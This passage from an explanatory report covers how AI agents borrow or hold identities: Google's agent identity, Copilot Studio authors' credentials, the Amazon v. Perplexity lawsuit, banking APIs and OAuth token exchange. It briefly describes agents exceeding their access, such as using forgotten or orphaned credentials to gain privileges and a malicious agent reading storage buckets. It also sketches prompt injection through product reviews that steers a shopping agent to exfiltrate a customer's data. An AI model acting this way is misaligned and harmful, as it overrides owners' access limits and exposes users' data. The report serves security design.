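Google has since folded Vertex AI into a larger product, the Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform, as described in ITPro's *Google expands Gemini Enterprise, consolidates Vertex AI services to simplify agent deployment*. Agent Engine is now called Agent Runtime. Google Cloud still attaches the shared service agent to a new agent unless the developer chooses something else, and its *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* (2026) list no change to this default between May and late November.

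Google now recommends another option, called agent identity. *Google Cloud expands Gemini enterprise agent controls* (Mitchell, 2026) lists it among the features generally available by the end of July. Each agent gets its own identity, based on SPIFFE, an open standard for identifying workloads. By default, the agent can write logs, call models, and use its own sessions, memories and sandboxes (isolated environments for running code). It can't access the customer's storage until an administrator grants permission.

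Google also ties the agent's token to a certificate that the agent holds, and automatically renews the 24-hour certificate before it expires. Google's services reject the token if someone uses it outside the agent's environment, according to Google Cloud's *Use Agent Identity with Agent Runtime*. Customers can turn this protection off, for example to let agents share tokens, but Google strongly discourages it.

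With these settings, Unit 42's agent could not have read the buckets. The narrow permissions would have mattered more than the certificate, because a malicious agent can send its requests from inside the environment where the token still works.

Agent identity also makes the logs more useful. When an agent with its own identity acts for a user, the log includes both the agent and the user. Google says it can be hard to tell on whose behalf a service agent acted, although some service agents now record this.

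Developers still have to know about the safer option and select it. Google may be reluctant to change the default because some existing agents rely on the broader permissions, but it has dealt with a similar problem before. It used to automatically give the accounts it creates for customers' virtual machines the Editor role, which let them change most things in a project. Google now blocks this by default for organisations created after 3 May 2024, while older organisations have to turn the block on themselves. It could also restrict new agents by default without breaking those already running.

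Giving each agent its own identity also creates extra work. According to Google Cloud's *Agent Identity overview*, an agent that replaces a deleted one gets a new identity even if its name and code are the same, so an administrator has to grant its permissions again and remove the old ones by hand. To save effort, an administrator can grant a role to all agents in a project at once. Google suggests doing this for routine permissions such as logging, and granting access to data separately. If the administrator grants storage access to the whole project, the manuals agent can read the payroll files again.

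## An office agent that runs on its author's accounts: Microsoft Copilot Studio

An agent built in Microsoft Copilot Studio can run on the personal access of the employee who built it, even when it answers colleagues' questions. Google's customers, by contrast, deploy agents under accounts that belong to programs. Copilot Studio lets people make agents without writing code, so the author may well work in finance or support and never have managed a service account.

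### Building an agent

An agent's author writes instructions in plain language and adds knowledge for the agent to consult and tools for it to act with. Many tools come from connectors, ready-made links to services such as Outlook, Salesforce and SharePoint, Microsoft's system for shared files. According to Microsoft's *Use Power Platform connectors as tools*, the author opens the agent's Tools page, picks a connector and signs in to the service if no connection exists yet. The author can add a group of tools with one click. The Outlook mail group lets the agent read, draft and send email, and the SharePoint file group lets it list folders and read and create files. If the author leaves a tool's inputs for the model to fill in, the model chooses which file to open or whom to write to.

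Each connector tool has a setting called "Credentials to use". With end-user credentials, each colleague signs in to the service, which applies that colleague's permissions. With maker-provided credentials, the tool uses the connection of the agent's author (Microsoft's "maker"), no matter who is chatting. A new agent is shared with nobody, but according to Microsoft's *Share agents with other users*, the author can share it with individuals, a group or everyone in the organisation.

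### The default and what administrators can forbid

Connectors use end-user credentials by default. Microsoft says that if the author changes this, an automatic scan shows a warning before publication. A February post about common mistakes in building agents (Microsoft, 2026) gives the same default but also calls author authentication "the default setting of certain tools", without naming them.

Authors can make the change unless an administrator prevents it. According to Microsoft's instructions for administrators, both kinds of credential are enabled by default. An administrator can block the use of authors' credentials in an environment (a space where an organisation keeps agents under common rules) or in a group of environments. The block takes effect almost at once and covers existing agents, whose users must then sign in themselves. Microsoft first announced this control for October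 2025, but a later notice, reposted by itelio, gives 25 August 2026 as the general availability date.

Administrators can also limit how widely authors share agents and block particular connectors. Microsoft says every connector is available to every author by default.

A more selective check, which stops authors from sharing an agent that relies on their own credentials, entered public preview in July 2026. Microsoft's product roadmap entry *RM566873* (2026) gave September as the planned date for general release. This check seems better than a complete ban, because an agent that only its author can open doesn't give anyone else the author's access.

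### An ordinary question

Suppose Priya, a finance manager, builds an agent to answer questions about the expense rules. She gives it the SharePoint file tools, and because colleagues complain about having to sign in, she sets the tools to use her own credentials. Tom, who works in sales, asks whether he can book trips to the Leeds office for next spring. The agent searches for files that mention Leeds, finds a memo about closing the office in March, and tells Tom that he may not need to make the trips.

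Tom isn't allowed to open that memo, but the agent requested it from SharePoint through Priya's connection. That made the agent Tom's confused deputy, just as the chat assistant was when it told a warehouse worker the shift manager's salary.

If Priya had instead added the SharePoint site as knowledge, the agent would have used only content that the person chatting was allowed to see, according to Microsoft. But if she had uploaded the memo as a knowledge file, the agent could have used it to answer anyone, because Microsoft makes uploaded files available to all of an agent's users. An author who doesn't know these differences could easily expose a file by accident.

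The author's credentials also cover actions. An Outlook tool set up this way would presumably search Priya's mailbox for anyone who asked, and send messages from her address. Microsoft warned in its February post that author authentication weakens the separation of duties, which means dividing a sensitive job between people so that no one can complete it alone. For example, a clerk who enters invoices could also approve them through an agent that a manager built.

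The agent's reach can grow without anyone editing the agent. If Priya gets a promotion and gains access to the board's papers, her agent's users gain it too. In *15 Ways to Break Your Copilot*, his Black Hat conference slides on the product's risks, the security researcher Michael Bargury (2024) listed shared author credentials as a cause of oversharing, along with the failure to allow for content added to a source later.

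Microsoft's security staff now report the same problem in customers' systems. The February post lists author authentication among ten misconfigurations and says that every user of such an agent "inherits the maker's permissions". Authors often choose the setting for convenience while testing, and it stays in place after publication. The post also warns about unused agents whose author connections still work and agents whose owners have left the organisation.

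Microsoft doesn't say how many agents are affected and describes no actual leak. It also sells Defender, the security product whose searches find these agents. The post is good evidence that people use the setting, but not of how often someone like Tom learns something he shouldn't.

### Three rules for 10,000 files

Suppose Priya can read 10,000 files and Tom can read 2,000. They can both read 1,500 of these files, so Tom can read 500 that Priya can't. Tom asks a question that requires 40 of the files they can both read.

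Under an author rule, the agent has the same access as its author, Priya. It can read 10,000 files for Tom, including 8,500 that he can't open himself. Tom can already open 2,000 files, so he can now learn from 10,500 in total, which is more than either he or Priya can read alone. A temporary worker who can open only ten files gets the same 10,000 through the agent. The rule is convenient because only Priya has to sign in, but the agent can't help Tom with the 500 of his files that Priya can't read.

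Under a user rule, the agent has the same access as the person chatting with it. When Tom uses it, it can read only his 2,000 files, so he learns nothing he couldn't have looked up himself. But administrators can let authors read transcripts of conversations with their agents, so Priya might see an answer that came from the 500 files closed to her.

Running an agent on each user's own credentials also causes practical problems. Every user needs an account with each connected service, and Microsoft lists some channels, including mobile apps, where user authentication for tools doesn't work. Microsoft acknowledges that sharing agents with connections to outside services can be "challenging", because an agent that works for its author may fail for everyone else. Gomez (2026), in *Copilot Studio*, compares this to the programmer's excuse that a program "works on my computer". The easiest fix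 is often to switch to the author's credentials.

The user rule also leaves the agent with access to 1,960 files it doesn't need to answer Tom's question. If a document it reads contains a prompt injection, the attacker can try to reach any of those files.

An intersection rule allows only what the agent, the user and the task all permit. The agent starts with at most Priya's 10,000 files, because she can't give it access she doesn't have. Tom can also open 1,500 of these, and the task permits only 40 of those.

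| Rule | Files the agent can read | Closed to Tom | Not needed for the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Author | 10,000 | 8,500 | 9,960 |
| User | 2,000 | 0 | 1,960 |
| Intersection | 40 | 0 | 0 |

It is hard to know which 40 files the task needs, because an agent usually finds them by searching a larger set. Priya could set a rough limit, such as a folder of 300 documents about expenses, and get most of the benefit. The rule can also leave a task unfinished. If Tom lacked access to ten of the 40 files, the agent would have to answer from the other 30, and Tom might mistake a partial answer for a complete one.

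Copilot Studio can enforce parts of this rule. Microsoft's *Where do I govern my Copilot Studio agents?* recommends that administrators approve only the connectors and actions an organisation needs, because this limits an agent's "reach even if its permissions expand". The approved list restricts kinds of action but not access to individual files. If it includes the tool for reading SharePoint files, an agent with Tom's credentials can still open all 2,000.

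Gomez built a set of agents that comes closer. Its three specialists, for sales, finance and inventory, use the same server, but each has its own list of permitted tools, and every call runs under the signed-in user's connection. The sales agent can't use the credit tools even when the user is entitled to, and no agent can exceed the user's permissions. ServiceNow's role masking combines the agent's and the caller's permissions similarly. However, a coordinating agent passes the whole conversation to each of Gomez's specialists, so one agent can still receive facts that another retrieved and that it couldn't have looked up itself. Gomez also says that nobody has tested the set end to end under a second person's identity.

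### Answers without the files

Sometimes a user should get an answer from data they can't open. In January 2026 Duffy, who had read-only access to a company's ServiceNow records, asked on Microsoft's support forum about an agent meant to answer colleagues' questions from those records. Duffy wanted the agent to use its author's access instead of each colleague's, and the maker-provided setting solved the problem. Author credentials also mean that employees don't each need an account with an outside service such as a weather provider. Microsoft recommends them for low-risk cases such as getting weather forecasts or finding the support team's phone number for a postal code.

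The argument also holds for some sensitive data. A company may want its staff to know the average salary for their grade but not what each colleague earns. A payroll clerk can read the records and tell people only the average. The intersection rule, applied strictly to files, would forbid an agent from doing the same, because the staff may not open the payroll files.

The company can get around this by granting access only to the average. Power Automate, Microsoft's automation product, lets an author build a flow, a fixed sequence of steps that an agent can call as a tool. A flow could take a grade, read the payroll records under a privileged account and return only the average. The agent would never receive an individual salary, so no question could make it reveal one. If the author instead gave the agent a tool that opens payroll files and told it to reveal only averages, individual salaries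 would stay private only if the model followed that instruction.

Even the flow can reveal one person's salary if it calculates an average for any group the user names. Suppose someone asks about five colleagues and gets £42,000, then asks about four of them and gets £40,000. The fifth must earn 5 × £42,000 − 4 × £40,000, or £50,000. Allowing only whole grades with a minimum number of people would prevent the simplest versions of this trick.

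Author credentials are therefore easiest to justify when the tool can return only the intended answer. Microsoft's administrative ban applies even to such tools because it covers flows as well as connectors, so it would stop both the average-salary flow and Priya's file tool from using the author's connection. Where a service supports it, the flow can instead connect through a service principal (an application's own identity) that can access only the payroll table.

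### When no user is present

Copilot Studio agents can also start on their own, such as when someone adds a file to a shared folder or at a set time. Suppose Priya wants a summary of last week's expenses sent to twelve managers every Monday at 6 a.m. No one is signed in then, so the user rule gives the agent no access. The intersection rule, read literally, also gives it none, because one of the three permissions is missing.

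According to Microsoft's *Event trigger overview*, event triggers and any tools the agent uses unattended can run only on the author's credentials. The Monday agent can read 10,000 files for a job that may need 40. If colleagues can also chat with it, they may reach data through Priya's credentials, a risk Microsoft warns authors about before they publish. She could avoid this by keeping the scheduled job in a separate agent that she doesn't share. *Secure Authentication for Autonomous Agents in Copilot Studio*, a practitioner's guide on reshmee.netlify.app, compares this arrangement to a service account and advises authors to limit such agents to well-defined, non-sensitive operations. If an administrator bans author credentials, these agents fail because each tool waits for a live user to sign in.

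Microsoft has begun to offer an alternative. A notice reposted by itelio announced a public preview, starting 30 July 2026, of triggers that run in the background on end users' credentials. An agent of this kind could read Tom's 2,000 files while he slept. That is better than giving him access to Priya's 10,000, but Tom would not be there to notice an odd request. If the trigger is an incoming email, a stranger can also decide when the agent starts and write part of what it reads.

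The agent could also have its own account. Moore (2026), in *Delegate shared business processes to agents that are more persistent and proactive*, announced such accounts for Copilot Studio in October, for agents that outlast any one employee's time in a role. An account that could open only the 40 expense files would suit the Monday job. Its access might grow, however, since Microsoft describes the access of agents with their own user identity as "persistent, accumulative". Colleagues may share another file with the agent for a single task and never withdraw its access. A separate account also makes it clear that the agent acted, but not for whom, unless its tokens name both the agent and a user.

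Twelve managers read the Monday summary, even though none of them asked for it. If one of them isn't allowed to open one of the 40 files, the email can reveal that file's contents to them. To follow the intersection rule, Priya would have to treat all twelve as users and let the agent draw only on files that every manager is allowed to read.

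## A shopping agent that logs in as the customer: Amazon v. Perplexity

Priya and Tom work for the same company, which can decide whose access an agent may use. A shopping agent works on another company's website, and that company may not want it there. Amazon told the AI company Perplexity to keep its agent out of Amazon's store, but customers could still use the agent while logged in to their own accounts. Amazon sued in November 2025, and US courts have since had to decide who is using an account when an agent shops in the customer's name.

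### Inside the customer's session

Perplexity's web browser, Comet, runs on the user's computer and works much like Google Chrome, with an optional AI agent called the Assistant. Suppose Leila has logged in to Amazon in Comet and asks the Assistant to buy a phone charger for under $20. The browser requests a page of chargers and sends the cookie that Amazon issued when Leila logged in, so Amazon recognises her account. Judge Smith explains in the appeals court's opinion, *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* (2026), that the Assistant takes screenshots of the page and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions for the next step. The browser then carries out that step, such as adding a charger to the basket, and sends Amazon the same cookie.

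Amazon therefore receives requests from Leila's computer with Leila's cookie, and neither shows who chose the charger. A browser also sends a short label describing itself, called a user-agent string. Perplexity could have used this label to announce that an agent was active, but chose not to. In *Demand to Cease and Desist*, Amazon's lawyer Kaba (2025) accuses Perplexity of disguising Comet as Chrome. Kaba writes that Amazon blocked Comet in August 2025, and that within 24 hours Perplexity released a version that got around the block. The companies dispute whether Perplexity knowingly changed the label in response.

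Logging in as the customer is impersonation, because Amazon sees only the customer. Perplexity defends this as a principle, writing in a blog post that "Your AI assistant must be indistinguishable from you" (quoted in Shopifreaks' *Amazon sues Perplexity over its Comet browser*). With delegation, Amazon would see both Leila and the Assistant, and Kaba demands something close to that in the letter.

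### Passwords and open sessions

Leila could instead have given her password to a shopping service, which could log in from its own computers at any hour until she changed it. Her password stays on her own device when she lends the Assistant an open session, according to *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (McSherry, Noble and Crocker, 2026), written for a digital-rights group and others that support Perplexity. Leila can watch the Assistant work and end its access by logging out. If Amazon asks for the password again before a sensitive step, the Assistant has to stop unless the browser fills in the password.

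While the session lasts, though, the Assistant can do nearly everything it could do with Leila's password. It can open her past orders, choose another delivery address or pay with a saved card, and the cookie doesn't limit it to buying one charger. The screenshots go to Perplexity's servers, so details of her account can end up there even if her password never does.

Meta's shopping agent, Muse, blurs the distinction between holding a customer's password and using a logged-in session. Amazon says Muse appears to capture and store customers' credentials (Constantin, 2026, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*). Meta says anything a user shares goes into secure storage, where the agent can use it without seeing it. That should make it harder for a web page to trick the agent into revealing a password, but the customer still has to trust Meta with the password.

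In November 2024, an earlier Perplexity feature called "Buy with Pro" placed customers' orders through a few Amazon accounts that Perplexity managed itself. Kaba says this broke Amazon's Prime membership terms and could make returns difficult for customers. Perplexity agreed to stop. Amazon has therefore objected both to an agent that used its operator's accounts and to one that uses the customer's.

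### Amazon's claims and Perplexity's defence

Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity's chief executive that Perplexity's AI products were not allowed to use its store, and it repeated this afterwards. Kaba's letter followed on 31 October 2025, and Amazon sued on 4 November under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US anti-hacking law, and a similar California statute. To win under the part of the CFAA at issue, Amazon must show that Perplexity intentionally accessed a computer without authorization, or exceeded its authorization, and obtained information by doing so. It must also show a loss of at least $5,000 within a year.

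Amazon argues that it had refused permission, so the Assistant's visits were unauthorized whatever the customer wanted. In its complaint, quoted in Insurance Journal's *Amazon Sues Perplexity Over ‘Agentic’ Shopping Tool* (2025), Amazon calls this a trespass with "code rather than a lockpick". It also argues that Perplexity is responsible for what the Assistant does, because Perplexity's servers direct it.

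Perplexity replies that the customer gave permission and that only the customer's computer contacted Amazon. It compares the Assistant to Apple's browser Safari, which can fill in an address and card number at checkout without making Apple the shopper. The comparison is weaker for an agent that also chooses the product, though Perplexity says the Assistant is software with no intent apart from what the user directs.

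The month after it sued, Amazon faced a similar question about its own agent, Kiro. It attributed the Cost Explorer interruption to the permissions of the engineer whose access Kiro used, and not to Kiro itself. The two positions don't strictly conflict, since the interruption was an accident inside Amazon and the lawsuit concerns an alleged intrusion from outside. But Amazon held the person who supplied the credential responsible for the interruption, while in the lawsuit it held the company that made the agent responsible.

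### An injunction that never took effect

In March 2026 District Judge Maxine Chesney called the case close but granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, which applies while the lawsuit continues. Chesney found strong evidence that Perplexity entered accounts "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon". According to Engadget's *Amazon wins a temporary injunction against Perplexity's Comet browser*, the injunction required Perplexity to stay out of the password-protected parts of Amazon's systems and destroy its copies of Amazon's data.

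Chesney delayed the order for a week, and Perplexity appealed the next day. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, then put the order on hold until the appeal was decided, as Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reported on 17 March. Three judges heard the case in June and cancelled the injunction on 4 August.

Smith wrote for the panel that the customer, not Perplexity, accesses Amazon's computers, using the Assistant as a tool. The CFAA punishes "whoever" gains access, which means a person or company, not software. Perplexity receives screenshots and sends instructions, but on the evidence so far, that is not entering Amazon's servers. The panel rejected the California claim for the same reason, even though the state's definition of access may be broader.

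Law360 reported in *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI* that Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider, calling Perplexity's tool "uniquely reckless". The court refused on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). The lawsuit continues in the district court because the appeal concerned only the injunction.

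Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September. Constantin reports that it relies on contract law and accuses Perplexity of telling the Ninth Circuit something inconsistent with evidence from Perplexity's own servers. The accusation could matter a great deal if Amazon proves it, because Smith expressly left open whether, on different facts, Perplexity might control the Assistant in a way that gives Perplexity itself entry to Amazon's servers.

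### Can a customer authorize an agent that the shop has refused?

The Ninth Circuit did not decide whose authorization counts in Leila's situation, because it held that Perplexity had probably not accessed Amazon's computers at all.

The same court had answered the question in 2016, in *Facebook v. Power Ventures*. Power Ventures ran a website that showed people their contacts from several social networks on one page. Users shared their Facebook logins with Power, and if a user agreed, Power sent promotional messages to their friends through Facebook. Facebook told Power by letter to stop and blocked its network addresses, but Power switched to new ones and continued. According to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026), the court held that a platform may revoke an outside company's access even when users have shared their credentials.

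The judges in that case imagined someone who borrows a friend's key to a safe deposit box and brings a shotgun to the bank. The friend can allow the visitor to open the box, but the bank can still ban the visitor from the building. By that reasoning, Leila could let an outside company use her account, but Amazon could still bar the company from its servers.

| | Power Ventures | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
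| Credential | Facebook logins that users shared | A session open in the user's browser |
| Who contacted the service | Power, as the court assumed | The user's computer |
| Disputed activity | Promotional messages to users' friends | Shopping that the user requested |
| Service's refusal | A letter and a technical block | Warnings, a letter and a technical block |
| Result | Power was liable | Injunction cancelled, lawsuit continues |

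Amazon's refusal of permission looks like a strong point in its case. Kaba quotes the 2016 court's warning that "technological gamesmanship" does not excuse a company after a service has revoked permission. But the new ruling depended on who contacted the service. Smith points out that the 2016 court assumed without discussion that Power had accessed Facebook's computers. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, welcomes the new ruling but notes that it does not overturn the 2016 one.

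Where the browser runs could therefore decide a case. If Perplexity ran Comet on its own servers and logged in with Leila's password, it would be in much the same position as Power, even if Leila's permission, Amazon's refusal and the charger were all the same. At the hearing Judge Eric Tung, one of the three, suggested that the user might be "giving the key to Perplexity", which then entered Amazon's computers, according to Stockopedia. The panel instead treated the user as the one who enters, with Comet as a tool.

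The difference has some practical basis, because a customer keeps more control over a browser on her own computer. The panel was also worried about customers, and Smith warned that Amazon's reading of the CFAA could make people like Leila accomplices to a crime. Because the CFAA is mainly a criminal law, courts resolve its ambiguities against liability. McSherry and colleagues add that Amazon's reading would let websites forbid password managers and screen readers. The Knight First Amendment Institute argues that it would also threaten journalists and researchers who study platforms through accounts that users volunteer.

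McSherry and colleagues gave the court another reason to rule for Perplexity. Most Amazon pages are public, and the Ninth Circuit had held in 2022, in a case about LinkedIn profiles, that the ban on access "without authorization" does not apply to public web pages. That ruling covers Leila's search for a charger, but not her past orders or the checkout, which require a login. Smith did not rely on this argument.

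Amazon can still set terms for its own customers, as the opinion says in a footnote. It could presumably close Leila's account for using the Assistant, and it may try to sue for breach of contract. Law professor Eric Goldman, commenting beneath McCarthy's post, asks where the ruling leaves Perplexity's users if Perplexity is not responsible. He sees a danger that people will unknowingly break the terms of websites they visit, but he also asks why the law should not support a company that has clearly refused an agent.

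### Security and commercial interests

Shops look for stolen accounts by watching for unusual behaviour, such as a sudden run of fast purchases. An agent's clicks can resemble a thief's, and the two are harder to tell apart when the agent passes for an ordinary browser. Kaba argues, plausibly, that Perplexity's concealment makes it harder for Amazon to manage such risks. The label would also help when something goes wrong. Without it, if the Assistant ordered twelve chargers instead of one, Amazon's records might show only that Leila had ordered twelve.

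A label would do less to prevent prompt injection. Strangers write many of the product descriptions and reviews that the Assistant reads, and any of these texts could include an instruction to open Leila's order history and copy her address into a form on another website. A logged-in browser agent can easily combine Willison's three elements of private data, untrusted text and a way to send data out. If Amazon knew an agent was present, it could withhold the order history or ask Leila to confirm a purchase, but the Assistant might still follow the injected instruction.

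Kaba cites press reports of attacks on Comet, including one in which a single click let an attacker use the Assistant to steal data. The Ninth Circuit nevertheless found Amazon's security evidence weak. Only one of the risks Amazon cited from its expert's declaration involved a shopping website, and that site wasn't Amazon's. Perplexity also said that it had addressed the risks and that the expert had been unable to reproduce them fully. But the judges were considering whether Amazon needed an injunction and did not decide whether browser agents are safe.

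Some of Amazon's complaints have little to do with security. In the letter, Kaba wrote that Comet may not choose the best price or delivery method, and that it doesn't offer to add a product to an existing delivery. These objections would remain even if the Assistant identified itself and resisted every prompt injection. Smith considered a worse shopping experience a rather abstract harm, and thought it unclear how much customers would blame the Assistant for it, since they had chosen to use it.

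Amazon has a strong financial reason to keep customers on its own pages. Shopifreaks puts its advertising business at $60 billion, and ads are less useful when an agent goes straight to the product a customer wants. Amazon also has its own AI shopping assistant, Rufus. According to PPC Land's *Amazon demands Perplexity stop AI shopping in Comet browser dispute*, Amazon was testing a "Buy For Me" feature that buys from other companies' websites, and had moved to block AI bots from several rivals. Its chief executive said the company was also talking to agent makers about possible partnerships.

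Perplexity also has a business interest in defending users' freedom. The company spent large sums on Comet, and a shopping agent is worth much less if the largest online shop can exclude it. Perplexity may also gain information about customers. Kaba says that Perplexity's terms give it broad rights to collect passwords, payment methods and shopping histories. In a blog post quoted by Digital Commerce 360 (2025), Perplexity says that credentials stay on the user's device, but this does not cover shopping histories.

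Amazon wants shopping agents to operate openly and to respect a shop's decision about whether to admit them, which gives Amazon a veto. Operating openly would help with fraud checks and accountability, but Amazon could also enforce its veto more easily if agents identified themselves. Perplexity therefore has a strong reason to hide the Assistant even if it doesn't want to deceive anyone about a purchase.

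### How banking moved away from shared passwords

Banks had a similar dispute with budgeting apps that show a customer's accounts at several banks in one place. Many of these apps asked for the customer's online-banking passwords, logged in as the customer and copied the figures from the page, a practice called screen scraping. To the bank, the app looked like the customer. The app needed only to read balances, but the password might also let it move money.

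The EU's second Payment Services Directive, which applied from January 2018, gave customers the right to use such services. Banks could not require a service to sign a contract with them first. In return, the services had to register with a regulator, carry insurance, identify themselves to the bank and read only the accounts the customer had chosen. Technical standards that applied from September 2019 required the services to prove their identity with digital certificates. The UK adopted the directive's rules in its own law, and its competition authority ordered the nine largest banks to build a common interface and pay for the body that developed the interface's standards.

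To connect a budgeting app through such an interface, a customer logs in on the bank's own website or app and approves the connection. The bank then issues the app a token, usually through OAuth, as in Hardt's example of the photo-printing service. The app can use the token to read balances and transactions but not to make payments, and the customer can cancel the token without changing the password. If a bank's dedicated interface failed, the EU standards could still let a service go back to using the customer's login page, provided that the service identified itself.

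This worked largely because the law limited the banks' power to refuse access. A bank could block a registered service only if it had evidence of unauthorised or fraudulent access, and it had to report the block to the regulator. A budgeting app could therefore identify itself without letting the bank exclude it at will, whereas Perplexity would probably lose access to Amazon if it did the same.

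Regulators also kept registers of services, so banks didn't have to judge for themselves which ones were trustworthy. If a payment started through a service was unauthorised, the bank had to refund the customer but could recover the money from the service if the service was at fault. Bank accounts are also alike enough that a few standard operations, such as reading a balance or starting a payment, cover most of what these services need.

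Shopping agents have no comparable arrangement. No regulator registers them, and US law imposes no general duty on Amazon to admit them. Their tasks would also be harder to standardise, because searching for a charger, applying a voucher and returning a faulty product work differently from shop to shop. Leila has a good claim to let an agent read her order history, much as a bank customer can share a list of transactions. Her claim to send an agent through Amazon's search results and recommendations is weaker, because Amazon built those to sell its products and they don't belong to her.

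## Giving the agent its own identity: the NIST and IETF proposals

Under the EU's banking rules, a budgeting app had to identify itself to the bank as well as show whose account it wanted to read. The US standards agency NIST and the internet standards body IETF are working towards something similar for AI agents. Both want an agent to have its own identity and to carry proof of whom it is working for. Neither has finished, although most of the technical parts are several years old.

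### From a concept paper to "SI agents"

NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE) builds example security systems from commercial products for organisations to copy. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) proposed in February that the centre build such examples for AI agents, and invited comments until 2 April. The project would apply existing standards, such as OAuth, in the centre's laboratories and produce a practice guide.

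Much of the paper consists of questions. Booth and colleagues ask how to establish least privilege when nobody can fully predict what an agent will need to do. They ask how to tell whether a user may see an answer an agent has compiled from several sources, which was the problem when Priya's agent told Tom about the Leeds office. They also ask whether an agent's identity should be permanent or last for only one task.

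The project covers agents inside an enterprise, such as office assistants, security tools and coding agents. Booth and colleagues leave agents from untrusted outside sources for possible later work, so the guide wouldn't cover how Amazon should handle Perplexity's Assistant.

The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to the programme note for a November NIST talk, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). The centre has released a summary of the comments on its resource hub and now reviews feedback on a rolling basis. NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* uses "SI", short for "Super Intelligence", where the February paper said AI. The definition of an agent is nearly the same as before, so the new name doesn't mean the project has moved to more powerful systems.

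The centre still lists the project as "Soliciting Comments" and has not drafted a formal project description, so the practice guide probably won't be published soon. NIST staff have started a series of blog posts, and the second, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*, came out in October (Booth, 2026).

### Four ways to give an agent too much

The series began in August with NIST's *Back to the Future*. Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo drew on the public comments and conversations with industry to describe five bad practices. Four concern how an agent gets its access, and the fifth is relying too heavily on human approval.

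When people share their own credentials with agents, nobody can establish afterwards who did what. Fisher and Galluzzo want each agent to have its own identifier, credentials and permissions, tied to the person or system that operates it. They concede that this is harder with consumers, because a shop has no control over a customer's agent and may not be able to tell it from the customer. The FIDO Alliance, an industry body for login standards, is in the early stages of exploring ways to issue agents with authenticators linked to a user. Fisher and Galluzzo add that people will go on sharing passwords unless the secure way is also easy. Priya switched her agent to her own credentials because that was easier.

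Organisations also give agents long-lived keys, which are often left unprotected in settings files and logs. Many agents exist only briefly, but their keys outlast them. Jadhav (2026) reports in *NIST and CISA finalize token security guidance for federal cloud systems* that in September NIST (2026) finalised separate guidelines on protecting tokens, which cover how to issue, verify and revoke them.

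Replacing keys with a modern system such as OAuth doesn't by itself fix overly broad access, because role-based permissions still accumulate. Fisher and Galluzzo expect agents to make this worse, since an agent tries several routes to its goal and may use data or tools that nobody anticipated. They warn that even a tightly restricted agent may find "orphaned credentials" and use them to gain privileges. Something similar happened at PocketOS, where the agent found a forgotten token.

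The remaining practice is to run an agent on a laptop under the user's own account. The agent can then do whatever the user can, and the computer records its commands as the user's. Fisher and Galluzzo accept that many developers will keep working this way. They recommend running the agent in a sandbox or hardening its "harness", the software that passes the model's requests to tools.

### Approval fatigue

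Having an accountable person approve each step seems to solve several of these problems, but Fisher and Galluzzo object that people stop reading the requests. They compare this to an attack in which someone who has stolen a password sends repeated approval requests to the victim's phone until the victim taps "yes" to make them stop. An agent that asks too often can wear its user down in the same way without any attacker.

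If an agent makes 200 tool calls in a day and only one is dangerous, a user who has to approve them all will soon start approving them out of habit. If the agent asks only about the three calls that delete something or send it outside the company, she has a reason to read each request. But somebody has to decide in advance which calls need approval, and a list of "destructive" commands like Supabase's would probably have missed Ben's theft.

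Approval fatigue also makes approval records less reliable as evidence. Organisations keep these records partly for non-repudiation, so that the person who approved a request can't plausibly deny it later. But the record of a click looks the same whether or not the user considered the request, so someone may be held responsible for a decision she never really made.

Agents may also ask people for more than a yes or no. MCP has a feature called elicitation that requests further details from the user during a task. If the user enters a password when asked, the agent can impersonate her again. Fisher and Galluzzo note that MCP's rules warn against using elicitation for sensitive information.

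They mention one promising alternative, a "flight plan" in which the user reviews and approves the agent's intended actions as a group. She makes fewer decisions and has more context for each. The plan's value depends on whether software outside the model enforces it.

### Alice's token and the agent's token

An agent with its own identity still has to show that it is working for somebody. OAuth has had a method for this since 2020, called token exchange and defined in the IETF standard RFC 8693. Suppose Alice asks a company's invoice agent whether a supplier has been charging the right price. The agent needs an invoice from the billing service. It already has a token that Alice received when she logged in, and another that it received under its own name. It sends both to the company's token service and states what it wants:

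```
subject_token:  Alice's token
actor_token:    the agent's token
audience:       billing
scope:          invoices.read
```

The token service checks that both tokens are genuine and current, and decides whether this agent may act for Alice. RFC 8693 leaves the policy to the organisation, though Alice's token can include a field that names who may act for her. If the answer is yes, the service signs and returns a new token. In simplified form it looks like this:

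```
{
  "sub": "alice",
  "act": { "sub": "invoice-agent" },
  "aud": "billing",
  "scope": "invoices.read",
  "exp": "09:20"
}
```

The "sub" (subject) field identifies the person whose authority the agent is using, and the "act" (actor) field identifies the party making the request. The other fields limit the token to reading invoices in the billing service for the next few minutes. The agent can't edit any field without invalidating the signature.

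When the agent fetches invoice 1187, the billing service can write the second of these lines to its log. If the agent had used Alice's login, the service could have written only the first:

```
Impersonation:  09:14  alice                      read invoice 1187
Delegation:     09:14  alice (via invoice-agent)  read invoice 1187
```

A log with both names would help an investigator in a case like ServiceNow's, though it would not have exposed Costello's impersonation of the administrator. With both names, the billing service can also, for example, let Alice approve payments herself but refuse the same request from an agent acting for her, which is one way to apply the intersection rule.

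Token exchange doesn't guarantee any of this. The actor's token is optional, and if the agent sends only Alice's, the service may return a token that names only Alice. RFC 8693 deliberately supports both impersonation and delegation, so a company that says it uses token exchange may be doing either. The billing service also has to log the actor, or the two log lines will be identical. The agent also holds Alice's original token when it makes the request. If other services accept that token too, a misled agent can skip the exchange and use it directly.

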